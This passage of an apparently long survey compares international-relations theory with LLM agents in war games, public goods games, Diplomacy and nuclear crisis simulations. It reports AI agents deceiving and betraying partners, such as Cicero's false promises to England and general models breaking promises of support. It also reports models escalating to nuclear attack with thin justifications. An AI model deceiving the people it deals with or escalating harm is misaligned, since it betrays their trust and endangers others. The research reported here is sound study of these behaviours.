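Such early wars are weak evidence about spirals of mistrust. A spiral grows as each side reacts to the other's precautions, but an agent that attacks in period 1 has not yet seen its rival act. The late wars cannot have come from such a spiral either, because the game offers no precaution short of attack, such as building a fleet, and allows no moves after an attack. The baseline war rate mostly reflects each model's assumptions about an unknown rival and the weight it gives to the best outcome.

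The agents' written reasons mention both greed and fear. GPT-5 argued in one game that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", and in a three-agent game it added that attacking would bring the best payoff if the others held back. Sonnet wrote that it chose to do nothing in order to test whether the two sides could cooperate. Chupilkin sorted these explanations by their main argument. In the baseline, 50.8% favoured cooperation because the ending was unknown, and 27.9% were precautionary. However, a peaceful game produces 20 explanations and a war in period 1 produces only two, so about 84% of the baseline explanations came from the 28 peaceful games. The percentages therefore reflect the models' reasons for keeping peace more than their reasons for attacking.

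### Does a third agent make the others more aggressive?

Chupilkin links the higher war rate among three agents to the theory that additional powers create uncertainty and reasons to strike first. But a third agent also adds one more chance that somebody attacks. A simple calculation, which is not in Chupilkin's paper, shows how much this could matter by itself. Since nearly all wars began in period 1, it treats each game as a single decision. If two agents attack independently with probability p, the chance of war is

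1 − (1 − p)²

A war rate of 65% implies that p is about 0.41. Three agents with the same p would go to war in about 79% of games (1 − 0.59³). The extra attacker would then explain about 14 percentage points of the 16-point rise in the war rate.

This figure is misleading because no model behaved like the average. GPT-5 and Gemini were already close to 100%, so a third agent could add little. Sonnet never attacked in the baseline, so adding a third agent that behaves the same way changes nothing. The next table repeats the calculation for each model.

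| Model | Implied attack rate per agent | Expected wars with three agents | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 68% | 96.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 50% | 87.5% | 95% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 49% | 70.8% | 81.3% |

By this calculation, the extra attacker explains only about 6 of the 16 points, and Sonnet accounts for most of the rest. Sonnet's change is unlikely to be due to chance. All six of its wars occurred in three-agent games, which would happen about 1% of the time if the wars were distributed at random among its 40 baseline and three-agent games.

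Chupilkin's counts of attackers allow a more direct check. In the baseline, 79 of 160 agents attacked, or 49%, which matches the average implied rate. With three agents, 149 of 240 attacked, or 62%. The rise extended beyond Sonnet, whose six wars involved between 6 and 18 attackers. Among the other three models, the share of agents that attacked therefore rose from 66% to between 73% and 79%. Individual agents became more aggressive, although the war rates of GPT-5 and Gemini were already too high to rise much.

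The result supports realists on this point, although Oye's theory predicts it too. The game also leaves out much of what realists mean by a multipolar world, because two agents cannot ally against the third.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found that larger groups did worse. Models wrote fixed strategies, some with selfish instructions and others with instructions to help the group, and simulated users copied whichever earned more. Selfish strategies took over in larger groups and left everyone with low rewards. But in one of the three games, contributions to a common fund double in value before all players share them equally, so each unit contributed returns half a unit to its contributor in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Larger groups in that game therefore had a stronger incentive to free-ride as well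 as more potential free-riders.

### A known last round

When the prompt specified exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in war. The usual explanation is backward induction, the argument that a known ending removes the reason to cooperate in the last period and then in each earlier period in turn.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves this formally for a game in which a player can give up some of its own reward to help another. The proof requires that a player's current move not affect its future reward. This holds if all later rounds take place and defection is certain in them. The proof does not cover Chupilkin's game, because an attack there cancels the later rounds.

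The prompt does not say whether the payoffs of peaceful periods add up. If only the final outcome counts, the argument holds and rational agents attack in period 1. Suppose instead that the payoffs do add up, with R for mutual restraint, P for mutual attack and T for attacking alone. Both agents attack in period 10 and receive P. In period 9, holding back against a peaceful partner is therefore worth R + P, while attacking is worth T. Peace must collapse from the start only if

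T > R + P

Rational agents could not keep the peace until period 10 with R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, but they could with R = 3, P = 2 and T = 4, payoffs that also fit the ranking in the prompt. The ranking alone therefore doesn't determine whether peace can last that long, and a model that treated it as sufficient had added an assumption, perhaps from the textbook game.

Backward-induction arguments made up 27.3% of the explanations in this version and 1.2% in the baseline. Of the 80 wars, 60 began in period 1, which is consistent with full backward induction. Chupilkin's averages imply that the 18 wars in periods 3 to 9 began around period 8 on average, which looks more like agents reasoning only a few steps back from the end.

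The universal war does not occur in games where players survive a defection. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, with the number of rounds stated in advance. In the last round of ten-round cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 but never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

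The results differ partly because the studies use different measures. If two agents each had an independent 57% chance of cooperating in the last round, both would cooperate in only about a third of games, and Chupilkin would count the rest as wars. Affonso's average may also understate how often Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates with a peaceful partner, because the programs it played against included an unconditional defector. It cooperated in 93% of rounds after a partner cooperated but in fewer than 5% after a defection.

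Models from the same company also differed greatly. Among OpenAI's models, the overall cooperation rate was 50% for GPT-4o Mini, 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and 48% for GPT-5.4. Among Google's, it rose from 8% to 57% over successive versions. Results from one generation of models may therefore poorly predict how the next will behave, even in the same game.

Smaller models may react to being told that a game will end without working backwards from its final round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the ending was uncertain than when it was fixed, but neither it nor the smaller models showed the round-by-round reasoning of backward induction.

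### Tournaments with an uncertain ending

If players don't know which round is last, the chance of another round determines whether cooperation can be worthwhile. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied this chance in seven Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. Six of them began with 24 agents, consisting of two copies each of ten fixed strategies and two language models. The fixed strategies included tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. In each of five phases, every agent played every other, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. The prompt stated the probability that the match would end after each round.

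The payoffs were R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 5. Against a partner that never forgives, cooperating throughout is at least as good as defecting if the chance of the game ending after each round is at most one half. Cooperation can therefore be worthwhile when that chance is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%. The next table shows the percentage of moves in which each model cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
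|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| 25% | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 95.7 |

Gemini closely adjusted its cooperation to the shadow of the future (the prospect of further rounds), while GPT-4o mini cooperated most when further rounds were least likely. The older Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate also fell, from 63% to 47%, when the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo's barely changed. With a 75% chance of ending, the number of Gemini agents grew from 2 of 24 to 16, and no GPT-4o mini agents remained by the third phase.

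Strategies that scored well in the tournaments multiplied, which resembles Waltz's idea that competition punishes states that do not adapt. But states do not multiply when they do well, and the researchers strengthened selection by squaring each strategy's relative score. They also ran each tournament only once.

The seventh tournament included three language models, a program that inferred its opponents' strategies and another that played at random. When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, all three models cooperated in more than 92% of moves. They differed most after a partner had exploited them. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again in the next round 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. A model that rarely forgives can thus still cooperate in most rounds if its partners rarely exploit it.

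Google's models attacked in most of Chupilkin's baseline games but usually cooperated in Payne and Alloui-Cros's longer matches. The model versions may differ, and only Payne and Alloui-Cros specified numerical payoffs and a probability of the match ending. Still, the contrast fits Oye's point about surprise attack, since a player in the tournament survives a defection and can retaliate, while an agent in Chupilkin's game cannot.

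### Messages that nobody had yet read

In Chupilkin's simulation, the war rate fell by 22.5 percentage points when agents could send public messages, even though they did not have to keep their promises. This seems to challenge Mearsheimer's doubts that rivals can communicate their intentions, but the timing suggests another explanation.

Agents submitted their action and message together, and others could read the message only from the next period, so no agent had read a message when it chose its action in period 1. Yet wars beginning in period 1 fell from 51 to 33 with messaging. This accounts for the entire decline, since one more war began later in each version. The messages agents read therefore had no measurable effect on whether they fought. Mentioning a message channel in the prompt may have been enough to make some models expect cooperation.

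Agents used the channel inventively once a game was under way. In one game, GPT-5 promised never to attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND", a rule that would make surprise attacks impossible if both sides kept it. But nothing could enforce the rule, and GPT-5 openly argued for attack in almost half of its messages.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let agents read each other's messages before acting. Four small open models played ten-round games under six framings, one of which was international relations. Messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

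One of those games was Harmony, in which cooperating is best whatever the other player does, so there is no distrust to overcome. Without messages, two of the models usually switched actions every round, even in Harmony. Across all models and games, messages reduced switching from 64% of moves to 19%. The rise in cooperation may therefore come more from steadier play than from reassurance. A better test of Mearsheimer's claim would use more capable models, deliver messages before the first move, and compare promises of peace with irrelevant text.

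Cooperation can also be mistaken for a departure from theory. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that compared models with the backward-induction prediction, although the models had not been told which round was last. With free messages and an unknown ending, the models cooperated in roughly nine moves out of ten through round 15. This is consistent with theory if players expect the game to continue.

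### Reasoning models, punishment and enforcement

Several studies from 2025 found that models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could put some into a common fund, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before its members shared it equally. If all seven used the same fund, each contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to its contributor.

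Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4. The agents had no assigned goal. Many of o1-mini's explanations cited its own payoff, while the cooperative models wrote more about helping the group. Agents that don't contribute are free-riding rather than attacking, so these figures measure selfishness more than aggression.

Agents could also join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. A punishment cost the punisher 1 token and its target 3. Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people in the original human experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), the reasoning model o1 cooperated less than GPT-4o and punished selfish players less. Reasoning models may thus be less willing to pay to enforce cooperation.

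By 2026, defection was no longer limited to reasoning models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, and all except the older GPT-4o almost always defected when they played only once. However, the prompt told each model to maximise its own points, so defecting was the correct choice in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

Their experiment comes closer than Chupilkin's to a test of enforcement, because the same models played the same games with and without binding arrangements. Under mediation, players could let a third party choose their moves according to a published plan. Under contracts, they agreed on payments that the program enforced. The table gives average rewards on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

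| Arrangement | Average reward |
|---|---|
| One round, no arrangement | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with records of past play | 0.23–0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Enforced contracts | 0.80 |

Enforcement raised cooperation most, as realists would expect. But contracts can both reduce the gain from defecting and compensate its victims, so the improvement does not show that agents had defected out of fear. Repeated play produced much of the same improvement without any authority. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others, average rewards under repeated play rose to 0.99. This favours Oye's account of cooperation under anarchy.

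Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round between 70% and 90%, which made little difference to repeated play. With their Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, a 50% chance is already enough to support cooperation, so this result is not evidence against the shadow of the future. Contracts benefited some models more than others. Averaged over all opponents, Gemini 3 Flash earned more than it would have under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 0.56. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts, so an enforced agreement can prevent mutual defection and still leave one side exploited.

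## Agents playing the board game Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, a board game from 1959, two agents can ally against a third, which is impossible in a two-player repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Players negotiate alliances in ordinary language and often betray them. Researchers have used the game to study both agents built specially for it and general-purpose language models.

### Rules that reward conquest

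Seven players control the European powers of the early twentieth century: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, and a power can maintain one army or fleet for each centre it holds. Powers that gain centres during the year may build units in winter, and powers that lose centres must remove units. The first power to hold 18 centres wins. Conquest therefore makes a power stronger, whereas the agents in the DeepMind commons gained no extra strength from land.

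All units are equally strong, so an attacker usually needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another power. Players can exchange private messages before each move, but these talks do not bind anyone's future moves (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*). Everyone then submits orders in secret, and all orders take effect at the same time. A player who was promised support therefore learns whether it is coming only when it is too late to change plans.

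Twelve centres are neutral at the start. Once the powers have taken them, one power can gain a centre only if another loses it. Common scoring systems preserve this conflict even when nobody reaches 18. One of them divides the points in proportion to the square of each power's number of centres. If six powers hold 5 centres and one holds 4, a power with 5 gets 25/166 of the points, or 15.1%. If it takes a centre from another power with 5, its share rises to 36/168, or 21.4%. The share of the power that lost the centre falls to 9.5%, and the shares of the other five fall slightly.

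The game is anarchic, but it is not a social dilemma for the seven players as a group. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) notes that no player can do better without another doing worse, so general peace cannot be better for everyone than general war. Agents that conquer their neighbours are following the rules, so their conquests do not confirm realism.

Two neighbouring players in Diplomacy face a dilemma, because they can gain by attacking a third together, but each may gain more by betraying the other at the right moment. The game can therefore show whether agents form alliances, keep promises that nothing enforces, and unite against a power that is close to winning. Even uniting against such a power would support realism only modestly, because any player who wants to win must stop others from winning first.

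### Cicero

Meta presented an agent called Cicero in 2022. A planning program chose its moves, and a language model wrote messages that fitted them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Cicero's planner looked for strong moves that stayed close to human play. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, describe the basic form of this method, in which the probability of an action a is

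π(a) ∝ exp[β log τ(a) + Q(a)]

Here τ(a) is how often a model of human players would choose the action, Q(a) is its expected reward, and β is the weight given to human habits. Suppose people honour an alliance 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and the expected reward for attacking is one unit higher. The agent attacks about 40% of the time if β is 1, but only 4% if β is 3. The agent's loyalty may therefore be copied from people, so it is poor evidence of what anarchy alone produces.

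Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 further games between Cicero and people who knew they might face a machine. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 of the games. If all the players had been equally strong, Cicero would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more only about 1% of the time. Cicero was therefore probably stronger than the people, but by less than its 20 wins suggest.

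Cicero's strength came mostly from tactics. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Xu and colleagues later trained a language model, DipLLM, for the version without messages. It won 22.3% of its games against a mixed group of agents, compared with 20.5% for Cicero's policy without its search step. An agent can thus play well without messages, but such games can't test whether agents keep promises.

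Talk may matter more among people. Li and colleagues examined eight negotiation tactics, such as building rapport and discussing moves, and found that players who used any of them more tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24, and players who were already doing well may have had more to negotiate about.

### Did Cicero deceive people?

Meta's researchers trained Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful" and said it would never intentionally backstab its allies. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues dispute this using transcripts of its games. In one, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England it would help defend the same waters, and once England believed this, it told Germany they were ready to attack. Cicero made the plan with Germany before the promise to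 England, so it had not changed its mind.

Another case resembles the security dilemma. Playing Austria, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and said it had expected Russia to attack first. If that was true, the attack was fear-driven. But Cicero gave this explanation after the move, to a player it still had to deal with, so it may have been only an excuse.

These transcripts show that Cicero deceived people, at least under Park and colleagues' definition of deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs for some purpose other than telling the truth. They do not show how often it did so. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure this with a program that extracted promised moves from messages and compared them with the final orders. The program flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero, and 1.5% of people's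 messages to each other.

The comparison suggests that Cicero was more reliable than its human opponents, but only about half of the flagged cases were real. The program that flagged them looked only for promised moves, so it missed false promises of alliance. The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies and 7.1% of those from other people. But they were poor judges, and correctly identified only five lies among 2,276 messages between people.

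People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. They marked 5.3% of their messages to it as lies (273 of roughly 5,150), compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other (45 of 2,276). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players did not expect Cicero to hold a grudge. If so, the prospect of retaliation kept some people honest with each other, as Oye's theory would predict.

### Promises by general-purpose language models

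Unlike Cicero, which was built for Diplomacy, the ordinary language models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) had no special training and played from a written description of the board. The model under test always played France, and small models with 24 billion parameters played the other powers. Each move followed three rounds of negotiation, and the game ended by the game year 1925.

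To measure promise-keeping, the researchers analysed eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types: defensive (such as non-aggression pacts), offensive (joint attacks), neutrality (staying out of a conflict) and support (helping another power's units or backing its position). If it found several possible promises, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy then judged whether France kept that promise in its next orders. The table gives the percentage of promises broken.

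| Model | Defensive | Neutrality | Offensive | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 35 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 | 44 |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 | 46 |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 51 |

(The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are calculated from the breach rates and the mix of promises each model made.)

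All four models broke about 60% to 78% of their offensive and support promises. They kept most of their other promises, though Kimi-K2 broke nearly half of its defensive ones. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as strategic, because the models broke the promises that most limited their freedom.

A simpler explanation is that a model can keep a promise of peace by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a correct order. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. The models had to work out how to support another power's units because the prompt did not list the ways to do so. The prompt also warned them that they would not see the full negotiation log when choosing orders. GPT-4o was told to count a failure to act as a broken promise, so it could count forgetting an ally the same way as deceiving one.

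Broken promises of peace are therefore better evidence of betrayal, and the models differed most in how often they broke them. Kimi-K2 broke defensive and neutrality promises more than twice as often as Gemini. It also made more offensive promises, but most of the gap between the models' overall rates comes from how often they broke each type of promise. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%. Both models played under the same rules and from France's starting position, so this is some evidence that an agent's character matters under anarchy.

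The judgements are uncertain. In a check of 50 messages, three GPT-4o judges agreed 84% of the time, but much of that agreement could have occurred by chance (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.5). Because all three judges were the same model, comparing their answers also can't reveal mistakes they share. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments per message, not per promise, so the breach rates don't show that language models are less honest than Cicero. Comparing what agents signal with what they do is a similar problem in simulations of nuclear crises.

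### Weak opponents and aggressive prompts

A strong opponent can punish betrayal, but the small models that faced France often could not. In one game described by Duffy and colleagues, Kimi-K2 threatened Italy, which a small model controlled, and demanded that it withdraw its armies. Italy withdrew them, but Kimi-K2 later invaded anyway. In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against OpenAI's stronger model o3 and gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, although its position was still defensible. Kimi-K2 was eliminated within about two years.

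Kimi-K2's play in two selected games resembles the realist picture of strong states making demands and weak ones giving in. Because the games were selected and involved different countries and board positions, they cannot establish that Kimi-K2 was responding to its opponent's strength.

The opponents also seem to have been slow to unite against a leader. Each model rated the other powers on a scale from enemy to ally. As a model gained supply centres, it increasingly rated the others as enemies, while their ratings of it stayed more neutral. Realists would expect the weaker powers to be more alarmed than the leader. The mild ratings may reflect poor play by small models, and they may not match the orders those models gave.

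The prompts also encouraged conquest. Even the basic version told each model to "achieve world domination" and "expand aggressively". With stronger wording, including the claim that holding still meant a 0% chance of winning, hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1% of Mistral-Small's orders. Devstral-Small, another small model, won nine of ten games with the most aggressive prompt and three of ten with the basic one. Holding still is sometimes just bad play, so the drop in hold orders does not measure aggression, but it shows how strongly the wording affected the models' play.

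Duffy and colleagues also looked at whether friendly talk restrained a strong player. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on their scoring system, but with messages its lead was only 0.65. They suggest that good relations made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. Such an effect would count against Mearsheimer's view of communication, but the difference between the two leads could easily be due to chance, since the reported p-values (0.021 and 0.79) imply that it is smaller than its standard error.

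All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Age of LLM* (2026) tests newer ones, including Gemini Flash 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in a two-player war game rather than Diplomacy. They accepted only 1 of 14 peace proposals and 3 of 46 ceasefires. However, peace ended the match in a draw worth one point to each player, while a win was worth three. If a loss is worth nothing, a player should refuse peace whenever its chance of winning is above one third. Two equally matched players should therefore both refuse, as in the game Deadlock, since each would average 1.5 points by fighting. The refusals therefore show little about fear or mistrust.

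### A version in which peace pays

Mukobi and colleagues changed Diplomacy's scoring so that players could benefit from peace. In Welfare Diplomacy, each power receives points every winter equal to its supply centres minus its military units. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible, and the game ends after a fixed number of years without a winner. As in standard Diplomacy, no authority protects the players.

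For example, a power that holds five centres and two units earns three points a year, but it would earn five if it disbanded both units. The 34 centres are enough for six powers to hold five each and one to hold four. If the powers divide the map this way and disband all their units in the first winter, six of them earn 50 points each over ten years.

Conquest can still score higher if nobody resists. A power could keep a unit for every centre while it fights, scoring nothing, and then disband its whole army. If the war takes the first four years, the power needs nine centres to beat 50 points, because 9 × 6 = 54. If the war takes six years, the power needs 13. The other powers can prevent this by defending themselves or by rearming when someone attacks.

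Mukobi and colleagues proved that such a peace can be stable on a simplified map with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral centre, everyone disarms in an agreed year, and the others punish anyone who breaks the agreement. No player can gain by breaking it alone, except when the agreed year is two years before the end of the game, which can leave too little time for punishment. This supports Oye's argument that cooperation is possible under anarchy when players can retaliate. It also partly fits realism, because the peace depends on the ability to use force.

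The researchers then had language models play the full game for ten game years, with seven copies of the same model in each game. In all five games they examined closely, GPT-4 agents took neutral centres, soon began to disband their units, and did not rearm. They ended up with few or no units and rarely tried to enter territory another power occupied. Powers took far fewer centres from each other than GPT-4 agents did in standard Diplomacy.

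Both versions have the same map and the same anarchy, so the contrast suggests that payoffs matter a great deal. However, the prompts changed along with the scoring, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of payoffs. The new prompt described points as investment in citizens' welfare and suggested that players with strong peaceful alliances might do well to disband units. GPT-4 also fought much less than people usually do even in standard Diplomacy, so its own tendencies probably contributed.

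Other models did worse. Claude 2.0 and GPT-4 earned more than agents that moved at random, but many of the smaller models did not. Scores rose when agents had more rounds of messages and fell when they had none. Unlike in Chupilkin's game, agents could read these messages before they acted. The higher scores may be evidence against Mearsheimer's doubts about communication, but messages could have helped simply by letting agents agree on who would take which neutral centre.

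### One aggressor among peaceful agents

To test whether the peace could survive an attack, Mukobi and colleagues gave one or two powers a different strategy. These exploiters began by playing like the peaceful GPT-4 agents. After three years, or sooner if the other powers had ten or fewer units between them, they switched to a reinforcement learner trained to conquer in standard Diplomacy. They switched back when an exploiter had more than ten centres or two years of the game remained, then disbanded their armies to collect points.

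A single exploiter could profit from the others' disarmament. The published measure somewhat exaggerates this, because it takes the best result from five countries, with one game for each. Even if exploiting made no difference, at least one of the five results would probably be positive by chance. But the game records leave little doubt that the peaceful agents were vulnerable. After Germany had captured an English home centre, the agent playing England still wrote that Germany was upholding its non-aggression pacts. In another game, Turkey lost all its centres to Russia but remained optimistic about everyone's commitment to peace.

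The agents therefore kept only the disarmament half of the stable agreement the researchers had described. They did not punish an aggressor or organise a joint defence. This fits the realist warning about predators among peaceful states. It fits poorly with Wendt's expectation that states with a history of cooperation will defend a victim together, since the exploiter attacked after up to three years of peace. Wendt could reply that the agents had exchanged friendly messages without coming to treat each other's security as their own.

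Mukobi and colleagues consulted experienced Diplomacy players, who expected more suspicion. None had yet played the new version, but they thought it very unlikely that all seven players would agree early and never deviate, and they expected betrayals near the end. Newer language models may also be less trusting than GPT-4 was in 2023. In Affonso's repeated games, Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection, which is the kind of response the peaceful agents lacked.

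## Crisis simulations with language models as heads of state

A Diplomacy player has few options between holding its units and moving them, but real crises have many intermediate steps, such as sanctions, mobilisation and nuclear threats. Some researchers have therefore put language models in charge of simulated states and given them long lists of actions, up to nuclear war. These simulations can show escalation, meaning a move to a more hostile or destructive action than those taken before, and where a model stops.

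### Eight nations and 27 actions

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. They tested five models, all now long out of date, and used a single model to control all eight nations in each run. The nations were named after colours and loosely resembled real countries. Each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers told the models in the prompt that their actions would have real-world consequences, and did not mention a simulation.

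Runs began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each opening ten times per model. They sorted actions into six levels of severity and scored them as

score = 2^x − 4

where x runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for nuclear attack. The six scores are −2, 0, 4, 12, 28 and 60. A nation that takes one de-escalating action, one posturing action and one non-violent escalation in a turn therefore scores 14. The table gives each model's actions in the neutral scenario as a percentage of all its actions, and its average score per nation and turn.

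| Model | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear attack | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.78 | 0 | 0 | 9.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.02 | 2.00 | 0.21 | 20.87 |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.74 | 0.03 | 0 | 4.79 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.84 | 2.58 | 0.20 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-Base | 11.60 | 5.65 | 7.08 | 19.10 |

GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 without the later training on human preferences that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It chose nuclear attack far more often than the other models, yet GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher average score in all three scenarios. The score adds up actions, and GPT-3.5 took about twice as many. The published counts imply that nuclear attacks made up more than half of GPT-4-Base's score but only about 3% of GPT-3.5's. A high score can therefore come from many mildly hostile acts or a few catastrophic ones.

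GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 were far more restrained. Neither used nuclear weapons in any scenario, and GPT-4 took no violent action in the neutral and cyberattack scenarios. Starting with an invasion raised every model's average score by only about one or two points, while the differences between models were as large as 16 points. As in the survival worlds, the choice of model mattered more than the situation, contrary to what structural realists expect.

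The simulation could also have contradicted the security dilemma, if nations had disarmed or left their forces unchanged. Instead, military capacity rose with every model and in every scenario, although disarming was possible and improved a nation's political stability and reputation abroad. This fits the realist prediction, but the prompts gave the nations good reasons to arm. Every nation read that Orange wanted to regain its historic territory "by all available means, including military interventions", whereas Mearsheimer's states arm because they cannot be certain whether a rival is aggressive. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study nations without conflicting goals.

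The models' stated reasons for attacking differed in quality. GPT-3.5, playing Red, justified a full nuclear attack on Purple by citing the threat from Purple's new nuclear weapons, which is the logic of preventive war. GPT-4-Base once justified an attack with "We have it! Let's use it." An attack made for that kind of reason is not a response to insecurity, so it is not evidence for realism.

The evidence that crises grew worse over time is weaker than the evidence of hostility. All models had positive scores after the first turn, which the researchers call initial escalation, but one posturing action cancels two de-escalating ones in the scoring. Average scores were higher at the end than at the start in every scenario, though most increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 changed most, and its average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral scenario.

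### A nuclear crisis between two powers

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested more recent models in a longer and more detailed crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one by each model against itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total. One state, Alpha, had the stronger nuclear forces, while its rival, Beta, had the larger army.

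The models chose from 30 described actions. Payne gave each action a number, which the models did not see:

- −95 to −5: eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture
- 0: return to pre-crisis positions
- 3 to 100: diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure
- 125 to 350: nuclear signals, demonstrations and threats
- 450 to 725: limited nuclear strikes
- 850 and 950: threats of strategic nuclear attack
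- 1,000: strategic nuclear war, with attacks on the capital and population centres

Each turn had the same steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its rival's credibility and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the rival's next action.
3. It chose a signal, which declared what it intended to do, and an action, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both actions together. The state that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap.
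5. If an action was at the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raised it by one to three steps. Only the state responsible knew that this was an accident.

A state won outright if it took a five-point lead in territory. Otherwise, the winner was the state ahead at the deadline, or after 40 turns if there was no deadline.

The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of escalation. Each model filled 14 of the 42 seats, including both sides in the game against itself.

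| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne labels the second column of figures "tactical use", but it also includes models that only threatened a strategic attack, because such threats are numbered 850 and 950. The true rate of nuclear use may therefore be somewhat lower. Payne also reports that 95% of games reached 450 or higher, which exceeds the rate for every individual model because a game counts if either side reached that level.

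Only one of the three cases in the last column was deliberate. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war on the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725, and accidents raised its actions to 1,000.

### Where the models held back

The longest peace was between two copies of GPT-5.2 in a dispute over the credibility of their alliances. They played all 40 turns, and neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. One side slowly lost territory but wrote that it wanted to keep "nuclear thresholds distant". In the same scenario, escalation reached 575 when Claude played against GPT-5.2 and 850 when Claude played against Gemini.

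These games had the same two states and the same anarchy, so structural realists would expect them to develop more similarly than they did. Each pairing played only one game, but the range from 125 to 850 is wide. The games also provide some evidence against an unavoidable spiral, since two armed rivals did not use nuclear weapons even though they had nobody to protect them.

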